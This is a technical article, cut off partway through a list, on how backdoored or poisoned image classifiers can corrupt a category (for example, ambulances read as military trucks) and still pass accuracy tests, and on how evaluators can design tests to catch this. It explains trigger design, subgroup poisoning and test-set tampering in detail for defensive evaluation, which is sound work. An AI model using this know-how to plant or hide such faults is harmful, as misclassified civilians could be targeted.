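# Testing classifiers for corrupted categories that accuracy scores miss

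## How a classifier can pass an accuracy test with a corrupted category

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed list of classes. A program that reads handwritten digits, for example, has ten classes. Developers judge classifiers mainly by accuracy, the share of test images they label correctly. An adversary who can tamper with the program or the images that go into it can change what one class covers while barely changing the program's accuracy.

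### What accuracy measures

Most image classifiers are neural networks, which compute their output using a very large number of adjustable values called weights. Developers collect example images, the training set, label each one correctly, and run a procedure that adjusts the weights until the output matches the labels as closely as possible, so nobody has to write down the rule that separates a truck from an ambulance. A network can match its training examples largely by memorizing them, so developers measure accuracy on a separate set of labelled images, the test set, which they keep out of training. *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification* (Miller, Xiang and Kesidis, 2019), a survey of attacks and defences, treats the result as an estimate of how often the classifier will err on new inputs. The estimate is good when those inputs resemble the test images, but an adversary may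 be trying to make sure they don't.

The intended category is the set of things a class label should cover, as the people who commissioned the classifier wrote it down. The learned category is the set of inputs to which the trained model gives that label. If *f* is the model, the learned category "ambulance" is every possible image *x* for which *f*(*x*) = ambulance, including images nobody has taken yet. Accuracy compares the two categories only on the images in the test set, and it weights each kind of image by how often it appears there.

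The set a classifier learns can differ from the true category even without an adversary. *Adversarial Examples*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, describes a bird recogniser that does well on ordinary photographs even though its learned set includes many obvious non-birds and excludes many obvious birds. The essay also recounts an experiment by Justin Gilmer and colleagues in which the true categories were known exactly. The two classes were points on concentric high-dimensional spheres of radius 1 and 1.3. After training on a million points, the network made no errors on 10 million new ones. Yet its learned boundary was an ellipsoid that, along most of its axes, lay inside the inner sphere or outside the outer one. Some points on the spheres therefore had to be misclassified, but none of them were among the 10 million randomly drawn test points.

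A subversion is a deliberate change that makes the learned category depart from the intended one. In the most serious kind, a reversed category, members of one class get the label of an opposed class, such as civilian for military. It is hard to tell from a finished model whether a fault was deliberate. A network that consistently mislabels one kind of input may carry a planted fault or may just be badly trained, as Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) point out in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of a programme on hidden faults in AI models run by the US intelligence research agency IARPA. For someone deciding whether to deploy the model, the harm can be the same whether or not the fault was planted.

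### An invented vehicle classifier

A hypothetical model sorts overhead images into four classes: armoured vehicle, military truck, civilian truck and ambulance. The people who commissioned it define an ambulance as any vehicle equipped and marked to carry the sick or wounded, whoever owns it. The test set has 10,000 images, with 1,000 of ambulances and 3,000 of each other class. An honestly trained version correctly labels 97.0% of the images in each class, or 9,700 in total.

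Now suppose an adversary has changed the model so that it classifies ambulances with an orange diagonal stripe on the roof as military trucks. The stripe has no effect on any other vehicle, and ambulances without it still get the right label. Whether an accuracy test detects the change depends on how many striped ambulances are in the test set and how they are labeled.

### Evasion, poisoning and backdoors

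The standard vocabulary for attacks of this sort comes from *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, current edition March 2025), a taxonomy published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It classifies attacks first by the attacker's goal, which may be to make a system unusable (an availability breakdown), to make it give wrong answers that suit the attacker (an integrity violation), or to extract private information. A corrupted category is an integrity violation. The taxonomy then classifies attacks by the stage at which they occur, what the attacker controls, and how much the attacker knows.

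In an evasion attack, the attacker alters an input at the time of use so that the unchanged model mislabels it. The alteration may be a change in pixel values too slight for a person to notice, or a physical object. Vassilev and colleagues cite an attack in which researchers put black and white stickers on road signs and a classifier misread them. Miller and colleagues list as a possible result of evasion an automated system that falsely targets a civilian vehicle.

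Poisoning takes place during training, when an attacker alters examples or their labels so that the model learns something false. Vassilev and colleagues divide it by effect. Availability poisoning degrades the model on everything, which usually shows up in the standard performance figures. Targeted poisoning changes the answer on a small number of chosen inputs. An attacker can also change the weights directly, which is called model poisoning.

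A backdoor is a behaviour planted in a model that stays hidden until a chosen trigger is present, which can be a pattern, object or property. Some sources, including the IARPA programme, call it a trojan. In a semantic backdoor, the trigger is a naturally occurring kind of object or scene, such as a red car, so the attacker need not add anything to the picture. With an added trigger, the attacker has to both plant the association and present the trigger. Vassilev and colleagues note that backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both training data and test-time inputs.

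Poisoning training images is the best-studied way to create a backdoor, but there are others. Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, describe attackers who edit a trained model's weights before passing it on, and attacks that require flipping only a single bit of a stored model. Such attacks may leave no trace in the training data.

Two measurements describe a backdoored model, and Abbasi and colleagues define both as probabilities. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary, unaltered test inputs that the model labels correctly:

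CA = Pr[ *f*(*x*) = *y* ], with *x* a test image and *y* its true label.

Attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs that receive the label the attacker wants:

ASR = Pr[ *f*(*T*(*x*)) = *y*\* ], with *T*(*x*) the same image after the attacker has added the trigger, and *y*\* the attacker's label.

The two probabilities run over different images, so nothing in the arithmetic stops both from being close to 100%.

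### BadNets

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) was the first to demonstrate that a classifier can pass an accuracy test with a corrupted category. In its scenario, a customer outsources the training of a network and accepts the finished weights if their accuracy on a private set of images reaches an agreed figure. The adversary is the contractor, who does not have the customer's images but can guess that they will be ordinary ones.

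Their main experiment used 8,612 images of US traffic signs in three classes: stop, speed-limit and warning. They added a picture to training images of stop signs, scaled to about the size of a Post-it note on the sign, and labelled those images as speed-limit signs. They did this with three different pictures and compared each resulting network with one trained without the altered images.

| Accuracy (%) | Honest network | Yellow square | Bomb | Flower |
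|---|---|---|---|---|
| All clean images | 90.0 | 89.3 | 87.1 | 90.2 |
| Clean stop signs | 89.7 | 87.8 | 88.4 | 89.9 |
| Clean speed-limit signs | 88.3 | 82.9 | 76.3 | 84.7 |
| Clean warning signs | 91.0 | 93.3 | 91.4 | 93.1 |
| Stop signs with the trigger, read as speed-limit signs | – | 90.3 | 94.2 | 93.7 |

The flower network's average accuracy is slightly higher than the honestly trained network's, and a customer who had asked for 87% would have accepted all three poisoned networks. Accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell in every poisoned network, by twelve points in the worst case, and someone who could compare them with the honestly trained network would have noticed. But the customer has no such network, which is why they hired a contractor. An evaluator also cannot count on an attack lowering accuracy on a single class. When Reese and colleagues built thousands of test models for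 the IARPA programme, they kept accuracy on ordinary images as high as they could, so that detectors would have to find the backdoor itself rather than rely on general misclassification.

Gu and colleagues also ran a control, which matters because a sticker on a sign might confuse any network. In a second version of the attack, where a yellow square produced a random wrong label, the unpoisoned network's accuracy fell from 90.0% on clean signs to 82.0% on signs with the square. The poisoned network's accuracy fell from 86.4% to 1.3%, so most of the failure came from the training rather than the sticker. In the evasion attack with black and white stickers, the attacker has to find a pattern that happens to fool a sound model, whereas a backdoor attacker can pick any convenient object and train the model to respond to it. When the team stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office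 and photographed it, the backdoored network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

The backdoor also still worked after the network was retrained for a new task. Gu and colleagues retrained the final layers of a poisoned US sign classifier on clean images of Swedish signs, as someone who downloaded it might. The retrained network was 74.9% accurate on clean Swedish signs, better than the 72.7% of a network built from an unpoisoned one, but its accuracy fell to 61.6% when the trigger was present.

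### Three ways of passing

A subverted model passes most simply when the test contains none of the inputs it fails on. If none of the 1,000 ambulances in the invented test set has an orange stripe, the corrupted model scores 97.0%, the same as the uncorrupted one. Ten times as many images from the same source would not help. A trigger invented by the attacker has no reason to appear in anybody's test images, a conclusion Gu and colleagues drew from a first experiment on handwritten digits. The trigger in that experiment was one bright pixel in a corner, the error rate on clean digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and a validation set of only clean images could not expose the attack. An ordinary test is even less able to detect evasion, because the failing inputs do not exist until the attacker makes them.

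The failing inputs may also be in the test but too rare to move the average. Suppose that 30 of the ambulance images show the stripe. The honest model would get about 29 of them right and the corrupted model gets none, so the number of correct answers falls from 9,700 to about 9,671 and accuracy from 97.0% to about 96.7%. In general,

drop in accuracy = (share of the test set in the affected group) × (drop in accuracy within that group),

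which here is 0.003 × 0.97, or 0.29 of a percentage point.

A different draw of 10,000 images from the same source would give a slightly different score for the same model. For a model whose true accuracy is 97%, the standard error is √(0.97 × 0.03 / 10,000), or about 0.17 percentage points, so 95% of draws give a score within 1.96 times that, or about 0.33 points, of 97%. This means an uncorrupted model would make between about 267 and 333 errors in 95% of draws. The corrupted one makes about 329, so nobody could tell the two apart from the score, even knowing that 97.0% was the figure to expect.

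An evaluator usually doesn't know the baseline accuracy and has only the threshold set in a contract. If the threshold is 95%, the model would fail only if the stripe appeared on more than 200 test images, a fifth of all the ambulances. A larger test reduces chance variation (to about 0.11 of a percentage point with 100,000 images) but doesn't provide the missing baseline. *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jagielski and Severi, 2020) showed that poisoning can also make a model fail on a naturally occurring subgroup, without any artificial mark as a trigger.

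The third possibility is that someone tampered with the test. Miller and colleagues note that an attacker may put poisoned samples in the validation and test sets as well as the training set. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (Wu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) studies language-model benchmarks whose test questions and reference answers an adversary controls. In the vehicle example, the attacker would only need to relabel the 30 striped ambulances in the test set as military trucks. The corrupted model would then match the labels on all 30 and score 97.0%, while the uncorrupted model would be marked wrong on the 29 it had classified correctly and score about 96.7%. An evaluator choosing between them on accuracy would have a small reason to prefer the corrupted one.

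Deleting the 30 images would work nearly as well for the attacker and leave fewer traces. Both forms of tampering undermine an assumption behind most detection research, that the defender has a trusted set of clean images. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) observe in *SoK*, a review of 183 published defences against backdoors, that researchers normally assume this, whatever else the defender may lack.

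### Why the reversal is usually conditional

An adversary could try to make the classifier label every ambulance as a military truck. In the invented test, this would turn about 970 correct answers into errors and lower accuracy to 87.3%, a drop about thirty times the margin of chance. A breakdown by class would show no ambulance labelled correctly. Anyone who knew what an ambulance looked like would also notice the fault on the first day of use.

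Researchers have reasoned the same way about real systems. In an attack by Shen and colleagues, poisoning 10% of the training data caused a chosen class to be misclassified with 99% success. Gu and colleagues later judged that such a model was unlikely to be deployed, because a validation set would reveal how badly it performed. In *AutoDetect*, a 2025 study of military vehicle detection from the Dutch research organisation TNO, Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues likewise expect extensive testing to catch a model that fails on an entire class without any trigger. They consider the realistic attack to be a printed patch that someone attaches to a vehicle in the field.

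This reasoning holds only if the tester checks the results for each class. If the test set had contained 100 ambulances among its 10,000 images, reversing the model's answers on all of them would have lowered its overall accuracy by less than one point, and it would still have easily passed a 95% threshold. A tester who reads only the overall score can miss the loss of an entire rare class, and classes that are very important in war, such as ambulances, may well be rare in the available images. However, a breakdown by class takes almost no effort to produce, and a competent adversary will assume that someone will ask for one.

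An adversary can hide a corrupted category by making the model fail only under a certain condition, so that an ordinary test contains none of these failures, or few enough to pass for noise. The condition can also give the adversary control over when the failures happen. An attacker who can paint the stripe can choose which ambulances the model will report as military trucks, and on which day. Reese and colleagues trained models with several kinds of condition. Some triggers worked on every class, while others worked only on one source class, as the stripe does, or only in a certain position in the image or a certain colour. Each added condition narrows the set of inputs on which the model fails, so a tester is less likely to come across one by accident.

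### What the evaluator has to work with

Which tests are possible depends on what the supplier provides. Access is usually described as black-box, grey-box or white-box, but authors define these terms differently. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) defines white-box access as full access to the system, including its weights and internal activity, and puts training data and documentation in a separate category called "outside-the-box" access. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) counts the training data as part of white-box access. Abad and colleagues describe a defender who has the weights but no training data as having grey-box access. Vassilev and colleagues use the same three terms for what the attacker knows. It is safer to state whether the tester has the predictions, the weights, the training data or control of training.

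An evaluator who can see only a classifier's predictions can measure its accuracy on any group of images they think to collect, and can check whether a suspected marking changes the label. But testing this way is a poor way to find a trigger nobody suspects, because there are too many possible patterns to test. A five-by-five grid of black or white squares allows more than 33 million patterns, before any choice of size, colour or position. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) notes that black-box methods have proved unreliable for detecting backdoors.

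Buyers often get a model's weights without its training data. The IARPA programme concentrated on that situation because many organisations obtain models from vendors or public repositories and cannot inspect how they were made. In other cases, the training data is available but the weights are not. Liezenga and colleagues worked on the training images alone because a method that needs only the data works for any model, although it cannot find a change that someone later made to the weights.

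An evaluator who controls training is in the best position and can act at every stage. *Variance-Based Defense Against Blended Backdoor Attacks* (2025) groups defences by whether they operate before training, during it, after it, or on inputs at the time of use. In the review by Abad and colleagues, nearly 60% of the defences worked on the finished model and 33% worked during training, while methods that screen the data beforehand were rare. They consider this a weakness of the field, because a defender who starts with the finished model is acting after the attack has succeeded.

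Each of the lower rows in the table assumes that the evaluator can also obtain predictions. "Trigger reconstruction" means working backwards from a model to a pattern that forces a given label. A "reference pool" is a set of clean and poisoned models that the evaluator trains to compare with the suspect one.

| What the evaluator has | Tests it allows | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | Accuracy by class and subgroup; the same image with and without a suspected marking; altered inputs found by trial and error | Triggers nobody thought to try |
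| Weights | Altered inputs computed from the model itself; trigger reconstruction; inspection of internal activity; comparison with a reference pool | Which examples, if any, taught the fault |
| Training data | Search for wrong labels, odd images and repeated patterns; counts of each marking under each label | Changes made to the weights after training |
| Control of training | Removal of suspect examples and retraining; training methods that limit the effect of poison; a reference pool built with the same data and settings | Poison that the data search missed |

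## Building a test set that can expose a reversed category

An evaluator who can see only a model's predictions can still choose which images to show it. Standard testing makes little use of that choice because it assumes that the images the model receives in use will follow the same distribution as those its developers collected. Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2014), in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, call this the stationarity assumption and point out that an adaptive adversary breaks it, because nobody can predict the number or kind of attacks from past data. They recommend a what-if analysis in which, before deployment, the designer describes an attack, builds the data it would produce, and measures how the classifier performs on that data.

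Their description of an attack covers the adversary's goal, what the adversary knows about the classifier, which training and test data the adversary can alter, and the strategy a rational adversary would then follow. In a 2023 set of slides, *Adversarial Machine Learning: Categories, Concepts, and Current Landscape*, Philip Kegelmeyer of Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory, adds the adversary's costs. He advises spending 1% of a project's initial budget on writing the description. For the invented vehicle classifier, the goal might be to make it report certain ambulances as military trucks. The adversary knows the list of classes, can bribe someone at the labelling contractor, and can paint roofs. An evaluator who has written down that the adversary can paint roofs will want roof markings in the test set.

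### Writing down the category

Labellers will disagree about some images even with a written definition of an ambulance (a vehicle equipped and marked for the sick or wounded, whoever owns it). If a supplier's model fails on a group of ambulances, the supplier could argue that the definition never covered them. The people commissioning the model should therefore decide in advance how to label borderline cases.

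| Case | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Army truck with stretchers inside and a red cross on the roof | Ambulance | Ownership is irrelevant |
| Armoured carrier fitted out and marked for the wounded | Ambulance | The definition doesn't mention the chassis |
| Unmarked van carrying wounded people | Civilian truck | No marking |
| Ambulance whose roof is under snow | Ambulance | The marking exists, though the image doesn't show it |
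| Former civilian ambulance, equipment gone, cross still on the roof | Civilian truck | Not equipped, though no overhead image could reveal that |

The last two rows show a weakness in the definition: it describes vehicles, but the classifier only has pictures of their roofs. The commissioners might decide to count any vehicle with a visible medical marking as an ambulance. The class would then include the former ambulance, and whether that is a good idea depends on how serious each kind of mistake would be.

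### Pricing the confusions

Accuracy counts every error the same. A penalty table assigns a separate penalty to each pair of true and predicted classes. The commissioners should set these penalties before they see any results. The penalties below are invented, in arbitrary units, for a system whose output might lead someone to open fire.

| True class | Read as armoured | Read as military truck | Read as civilian truck | Read as ambulance |
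|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armoured vehicle | 0 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Military truck | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Civilian truck | 50 | 50 | 0 | 1 |
| Ambulance | 100 | 100 | 2 | 0 |

Suppose the honest model makes 300 errors on the 10,000 test images, spread evenly over the wrong classes, for a total penalty of 5,710 units. If 30 of the test ambulances carry the orange stripe, the corrupted model's total penalty is about 8,650 units, or 51% higher. That increase is roughly five times the chance variation in the honest model's total (one standard deviation is about 600 units). In plain accuracy, the same 29 extra errors were less than twice the chance variation. Almost all of the added penalty comes from one cell of the table, where the number of ambulances read as military trucks rises from about 10 to about 40.

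An adversary may want to cause an error even when its assigned penalty is low. Misclassifying an armoured vehicle as an ambulance has a penalty of only 5 here, but an enemy who wanted to move tanks unnoticed would value that error highly, so the test should cover that direction too.

Some errors do more harm than others, which is another reason to ask the supplier for the model's scores as well as its final label. Kegelmeyer's slides describe a friend-or-foe system whose classes include enemy tanks and a bus full of schoolchildren. The system might label an image "enemy tank" with scores of 0.7 for the tank and 0 for the bus, or 0.4 for the tank and 0.2 for the bus, and an operator would want to know which. However, the scores also make it easier for an outsider to reconstruct secret training images.

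### Listing the subgroups an adversary would choose

The subgroup poisoning mentioned earlier shows how an attacker chooses a target. In the experiments by Jagielski and Severi, the attacker can only add examples to the training set, never sees the rest of it or the model's weights, and changes nothing when the model is used. The attacker does have separate data from the same source. The attacker picks a subgroup, takes examples of it from that data, gives them all the same wrong label and adds them to the training set. The experiments measure target damage, which is the rise in the error rate on new members of the subgroup, and collateral damage, which is the rise on everything else.

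Adding 126 mislabelled images to 25,000 from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, raised a large network's error on one subgroup by 74 percentage points. Adding 29 faces to 7,000 raised a gender classifier's error on one subgroup by 50 points. In attacks of the same relative size on the five worst-hit subgroups, error outside the targeted subgroup rose by an average of 1.3 points on the photographs and 2.9 on the faces.

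The attackers chose subgroups either by attributes that people had annotated, such as age and race, or by clustering inputs that had similar internal representations in a trained network. Clusters usually worked better. When the attackers added two poisoned examples for every genuine one in the subgroup, the five worst-hit subgroups in a smaller face model lost 19 points on average if they were defined by annotations and 34 if they were defined by clusters. An evaluator will naturally list subgroups that have names, and so may miss these clusters.

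Jagielski and Severi also prove a limit on automatic defences. If a learning method classifies each subgroup using only that subgroup's examples, then for a training set of *n* examples in *k* subgroups there is always an attack of at most *n*/*k* examples that changes the result more often than not. More varied data has more subgroups, so the attack needs fewer examples. The proof covers simple methods such as nearest-neighbour classification. It is less certain that it describes neural networks, since some subgroups in the experiments resisted attack and none fell to zero accuracy. The proof also doesn't rule out defences that involve people. Jagielski and Severi suggest a diverse, carefully annotated validation set, but note that whoever builds it has to know which subgroups might be attacked.

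A subgroup can be as small as one person. Kegelmeyer's slides describe an attack in which researchers directly edited the weights of a face-recognition network. The edited model was 99.35% accurate overall but identified new pictures of Morgan Freeman as Scarlett Johansson 91.51% of the time.

For the ambulances, the list might start with owner, chassis, paint colour and every roof marking that real fleets use. It should also include anything an adversary could cheaply apply, such as stripes, tarpaulins or panels, and conditions they could wait for, such as snow or low sun. The evaluator can supplement the list with clusters of their own images. These may not match the attacker's clusters, but in the CIFAR-10 experiments, clusters taken from a different network still allowed attacks that raised errors by about 15 points.

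### Images and labels the supplier never handled

Kegelmeyer (2017), in *Adversarial Issues in Machine Learning*, shows what can go wrong when the test labels share a source with the training labels. He trained a collection of voting decision trees on 500 examples for a pass-or-fail product inspection. He estimated accuracy by cross-validation, which trains on most of the labelled data, tests on the rest, and repeats with different splits until every example has been tested.

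When Kegelmeyer flipped labels at random, the model's accuracy on untouched data did not noticeably fall until he had flipped nearly 200. The cross-validated score dropped from the start, which made the tampering obvious. He then grouped similar examples and flipped every label in one group before moving to the next. After 100 flips, accuracy on untouched data was down to about 60%, but cross-validation still gave about 90%. The examples held out for cross-validation came from the same tampered groups, so the model's wrong answers matched their wrong labels. In a talk abstract, *Adversarial Label Tampering in Machine Learning*, Kegelmeyer calls cross-validation "actually deceptive" under this kind of tampering.

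As the random flips suggest, tampered labels can also make a useful model look bad, and an adversary may be content for the evaluator to reject it.

In the vehicle example, the bribed contractor would relabel every striped ambulance as a military truck before the supplier split the images into training and test sets. An audit of the training labels might catch this, but the test shouldn't depend on the audit. The evaluator needs images from another source and labellers who work from the written definition without seeing the supplier's labels or the model's answers.

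Correct labels are not enough if someone has altered the images. Tao, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *With False Friends Like These, Who Can Notice Mistakes?*, study what they call hypocritical examples: test inputs changed slightly so that a bad model gets them right. If the model *f* misclassifies an image *x* whose true label is *y*, a hypocritical example is an image *x*′ for which

*f*(*x*′) = *y* and ‖*x*′ − *x*‖ ≤ ε,

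where ε keeps the change too small to notice. In their main experiments, no colour value could move by more than 8 steps out of 255. A network trained on CIFAR-10 with 90% of the labels corrupted scored 9.8% on clean test images, about what guessing would give, and 100% on the altered ones. One small network with random weights and no training at all went from 8.6% to 99.6%.

Training a model to resist small alterations helps somewhat. One network trained this way scored 84.1% on clean photographs and 96.9% on altered ones, so a "false friend" could still hide about four-fifths of the network's errors. The evaluator of a finished model can't control how the supplier trained it, but can protect the test images, as Tao and colleagues also urge. The attacker in their experiments has full access to the model, and they leave open whether alterations made for one model work on another, so the supplier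 is the obvious suspect. The supplier should never handle the test images, and ideally shouldn't host the trial either. Tao and colleagues imagine an attacker disguised as a road cleaner who alters the signs along a route where self-driving cars take their permit test.

A cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a file, can protect stored images from undetected changes. *Poisoned Acoustics* (Dahme, 2026) proposes hashing every training example together with its label, and the same scheme works for a test set. A hash reveals only changes made after it was computed, so it should be computed as soon as the camera's files arrive.

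### How many images

Suppose a model makes no errors of a certain kind on *n* images. If its true rate of such errors is *p*, the chance of that clean result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance has fallen to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

Three hundred images without an error put the error rate below about 1%. If the test's only striped ambulances are the original 30, the model could classify them all correctly and still be failing on 9.5% of such vehicles. These figures assume the images are independent, and 300 frames of the same parked ambulance count for little more than one.

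Requiring a perfect score on every subgroup would reject good models. The uncorrupted vehicle classifier errs on 3% of images, so its chance of getting 300 in a row right is about 1 in 9,000. The 1% bound is more useful for a single harmful confusion, such as classifying an ambulance as an armoured vehicle. If the uncorrupted model makes that error on one ambulance in a thousand, it has a 74% chance of making none on 300 ambulances. If it makes one, the evaluator needs about 475 ambulance images in total to support the bound, and about 630 if it makes two.

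Detecting a complete reversal takes far fewer images than proving that an error rate is low. An unpoisoned model would get five striped ambulances out of five wrong only about once in 40 million tries, so five pictures would have been enough to reveal the problem with striped ambulances. Detecting partial damage takes more images. If poisoning has raised a subgroup's error rate from 3% to 18%, an evaluator who tests 60 images and investigates whenever six or more are wrong will catch it 97% of the time. The same test will raise a false alarm on an unpoisoned model less than 1% of the time.

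It makes sense, then, to test many subgroups with a few images each and save the large samples for the confusions at the top of the cost table.

### Testing many subgroups at once

Each 95% bound has up to a 5% chance of being wrong. With 20 independent subgroups, the chance that at least one bound is wrong can reach 64%. The usual remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted 5% by the number of subgroups. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, give the bound for any permitted error α as 1 − α^(1/*n*). They wrote it for small medical trials in which no patient has yet suffered a particular side effect. The number of error-free images needed for a 1% bound grows slowly:

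| Subgroups | α for each | Images in each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 299 |
| 20 | 0.0025 | 597 |
| 100 | 0.0005 | 757 |

The same correction limits false alarms. An evaluator who compares 40 subgroups with the rest of the data at the 5% level should expect two of them to look suspicious even if the model has no corrupted categories. Requiring stronger evidence makes small differences harder to detect, but it hardly affects the detection of a complete reversal. Five errors out of five would remain significant even after correcting for a million subgroups.

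A trigger may need both a stripe and snow, so the test set should also cover combinations of attributes, which is harder. Eight yes-or-no attributes produce 448 groups defined by three attributes at a time, but each image belongs to many of these groups. If each attribute appears in half the images, independently of the others, 2,400 ambulance images will put about 300 in each group, and 7,250 will meet the corrected standard. Ordinary collections are much less balanced than this, so someone would have to stage many of the scenes.

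*meval* (2025), a statistical toolbox, lets users set a minimum group size and a maximum number of attributes to combine. These limits keep the analysis manageable, but an adversary could hide a corrupted category in a smaller or more specific group. Some standard formulas also fail in small groups. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) finds in simulations that Wald intervals (the estimate plus or minus about two standard errors) are too narrow. When no errors are observed, the interval has zero width, which would imply certainty even after a single image.

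Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, improve estimates for groups with few labels by borrowing information from other groups. This is sensible when the groups are similar. But a planted fault deliberately makes one group different from the rest, and smoothing would tend to pull that group's error rate towards the average. The evaluator should therefore look at the raw counts too.

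### Reporting by pair of classes and by subgroup

Dahme's experiment with vehicle sounds shows that overall accuracy can miss a corrupted category. He relabelled 48 truck recordings as cars in a collection of about 9,600. Overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%, even though the model classified 95.7% of trucks as cars. Since 84.4% of the recordings were cars, a program that always answered "car" would have scored nearly as well. A table of true against predicted classes shows this error immediately.

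The experiment was small. The 48 recordings were about a quarter of all the trucks used in training, and Dahme tried only one compact network. Oddly, accuracy also didn't move, though missing nearly every truck should lower it by up to about 2.6 points. Dahme attributes this to accuracy varying between training runs by more than the expected drop. If so, that alone would make overall accuracy a poor way to detect the problem.

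Subgroup error rates should be compared among images of the same true class. *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation* (2026) defines an error attribute as one associated with a much higher error rate among such images. Suppose 300 vehicles in the vehicle test have the stripe and 30 of them are ambulances. The corrupted model misclassifies all 30 striped ambulances, but its error rate across all striped vehicles is only about 13%, which might be mistaken for the error rate on a group of hard images.

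### Changing one feature at a time

A paired test shows the model two images that differ in one respect. Painting out the red cross on an ambulance should change the label, because the marking is part of the definition, but adding an orange stripe should not. Both images show the same vehicle in the same setting, so differences in chassis, lighting and background can't explain a change in the label. If the stripe didn't matter, changes in the label should be about as likely in one direction as in the other, and the chance of ten changes all going from ambulance to military truck would be 1 in 1,024.

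The evaluator has to check whether the labels are correct, as well as whether they change. Dahme also trained a version of the sound classifier with a trigger, a small bright square on the picture of the sound. This model misread 94.87% of trucks both with and without the square, so it would have passed a paired test that checked only for changes. Digital editing can also leave traces that the model reacts to, so an evaluator who gets a suspicious result should repeat the test with photographs of a real painted roof, and run the same test on a model they trust.

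A tester can also turn the written definition into logical rules. *Attack logics, not outputs* (Dankworth and Schwalbe, 2025) gives the example "red and octagonal implies stop sign", a sufficient condition, and "not octagonal implies not a stop sign", a necessary one. The paper proposes training small add-on classifiers to read "red" and "octagonal" from the network's internal activity, then searching for slightly altered images that break a rule. The search could find an image that the network still labels a stop sign even though the add-on classifier no longer detects "octagonal". Checking only the final label would miss this fault.

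This proposal comes from a position paper without experiments, and a broken rule may only mean that an add-on classifier was wrong. In a simpler version that needs no access to the weights, people label the concepts in the test images, and the evaluator counts how often the model's answers break each rule. In the vehicle example, the model would break the rule "equipped and marked for the wounded implies ambulance" on every striped ambulance, but the evaluator would see this only if the test set contained one.

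### Looking for subgroups nobody listed

Automatic subgroup discovery groups test images by similarity and looks for groups with high error rates. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, tried it on a network that detects enlarged hearts in chest X-rays. They combined the network's prediction for each image with features from a separate, general-purpose image model, then used these to cluster 22,281 test images into 15 groups. Accuracy ranged from 61% to 92% across these groups, compared with 80% to 94% across groups defined by recorded facts such as age, sex and camera angle. One of the groups with the lowest accuracy contained many patients with pacemakers.

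The network called nearly everyone in the worst group ill, and about 61% of them were, which accounts for the group's 61% accuracy. The clustering used the network's own predictions, so it had partly just collected the images the network was most likely to call positive. This makes the group a less striking result than it seems. Other groups had no explanation in the records.

Bissoto and colleagues also created a known fault by adding bright vertical lines and a hospital tag to the X-rays. In the training data, they added these marks mostly to X-rays of ill patients, and the network learned to rely on both. Discovery separated all four combinations of line and tag without any information about them. An analyst who knew about only one mark and sorted the results by it would have missed the much larger gaps that the other caused.

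These marks were strong and common, and discovery methods do worse on harder cases. *Domino* (2022) correctly identified 36% of 1,235 weak subgroups that its developers had set up as a test, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) examined 886 publicly available benchmark cases and found that the model did better than average on a number of the supposedly weak subgroups. *CB-SLICE* (2026) recovers known weak groups more accurately by clustering only the misclassified images, but it works only on networks built to predict named concepts first and then use them to predict the class. A supplier's model may not be built that way.

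Somebody then has to work out what the images in a discovered group have in common. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023), people who looked at the same group formed different ideas of what the model was failing on. Even when a description fitted most of the images in a group, the model did not necessarily fail on every image that matched it. An evaluator who suspects that a stripe causes the errors should therefore collect new images of striped ambulances and test the model on them.

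It is also unsafe to repair a discovered group automatically by giving its examples more weight in retraining. *Like Oil and Water* (2025) tested methods that do this and found that they selected poisoned examples at least as readily as genuine minority examples, and so amplified the poison.

Discovery also works only if the test set already contains the failing images. If 1,000 ambulances from a source include none with an orange stripe, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that fewer than 0.3% of the ambulances in that source have one. That bound does not apply once an adversary starts painting orange stripes on ambulance roofs.

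## Testing the model on deliberately altered inputs

No collected test set contains the inputs used in an evasion attack, so an evaluator has to compute them. This is easiest with access to the model's weights, though slower methods need only its predictions.

### Searching for the worst alteration

The evaluator first limits how much an image can be altered. The most common limit is on the change in each colour value, usually 8 steps out of 255 for the small CIFAR-10 photographs and 4 for ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 classes. Other limits are on the overall size of the change or the number of pixels changed. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026), for example, tests robust CIFAR-10 networks by changing 20 of an image's 1,024 pixels.

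The next step is to search within the limit. A network's loss is a number that rises as its answer gets further from the correct label. Training lowers the loss by adjusting the weights. The search keeps the weights fixed and raises the loss by adjusting the image. For an image *x* with true label *y*, it looks for the alteration δ that gives

max *L*(θ, *x* + δ, *y*), with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε,

where *L* is the loss, θ the weights, and ‖δ‖∞ the largest change in any colour value.

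Nobody can try every allowed image. The usual shortcut is projected gradient descent, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, proposed as the standard attack for training and testing networks. It works as follows:

1. Start at a random point within the limit around the original image.
2. Compute the gradient, which gives the effect on the loss of a tiny change in each colour value.
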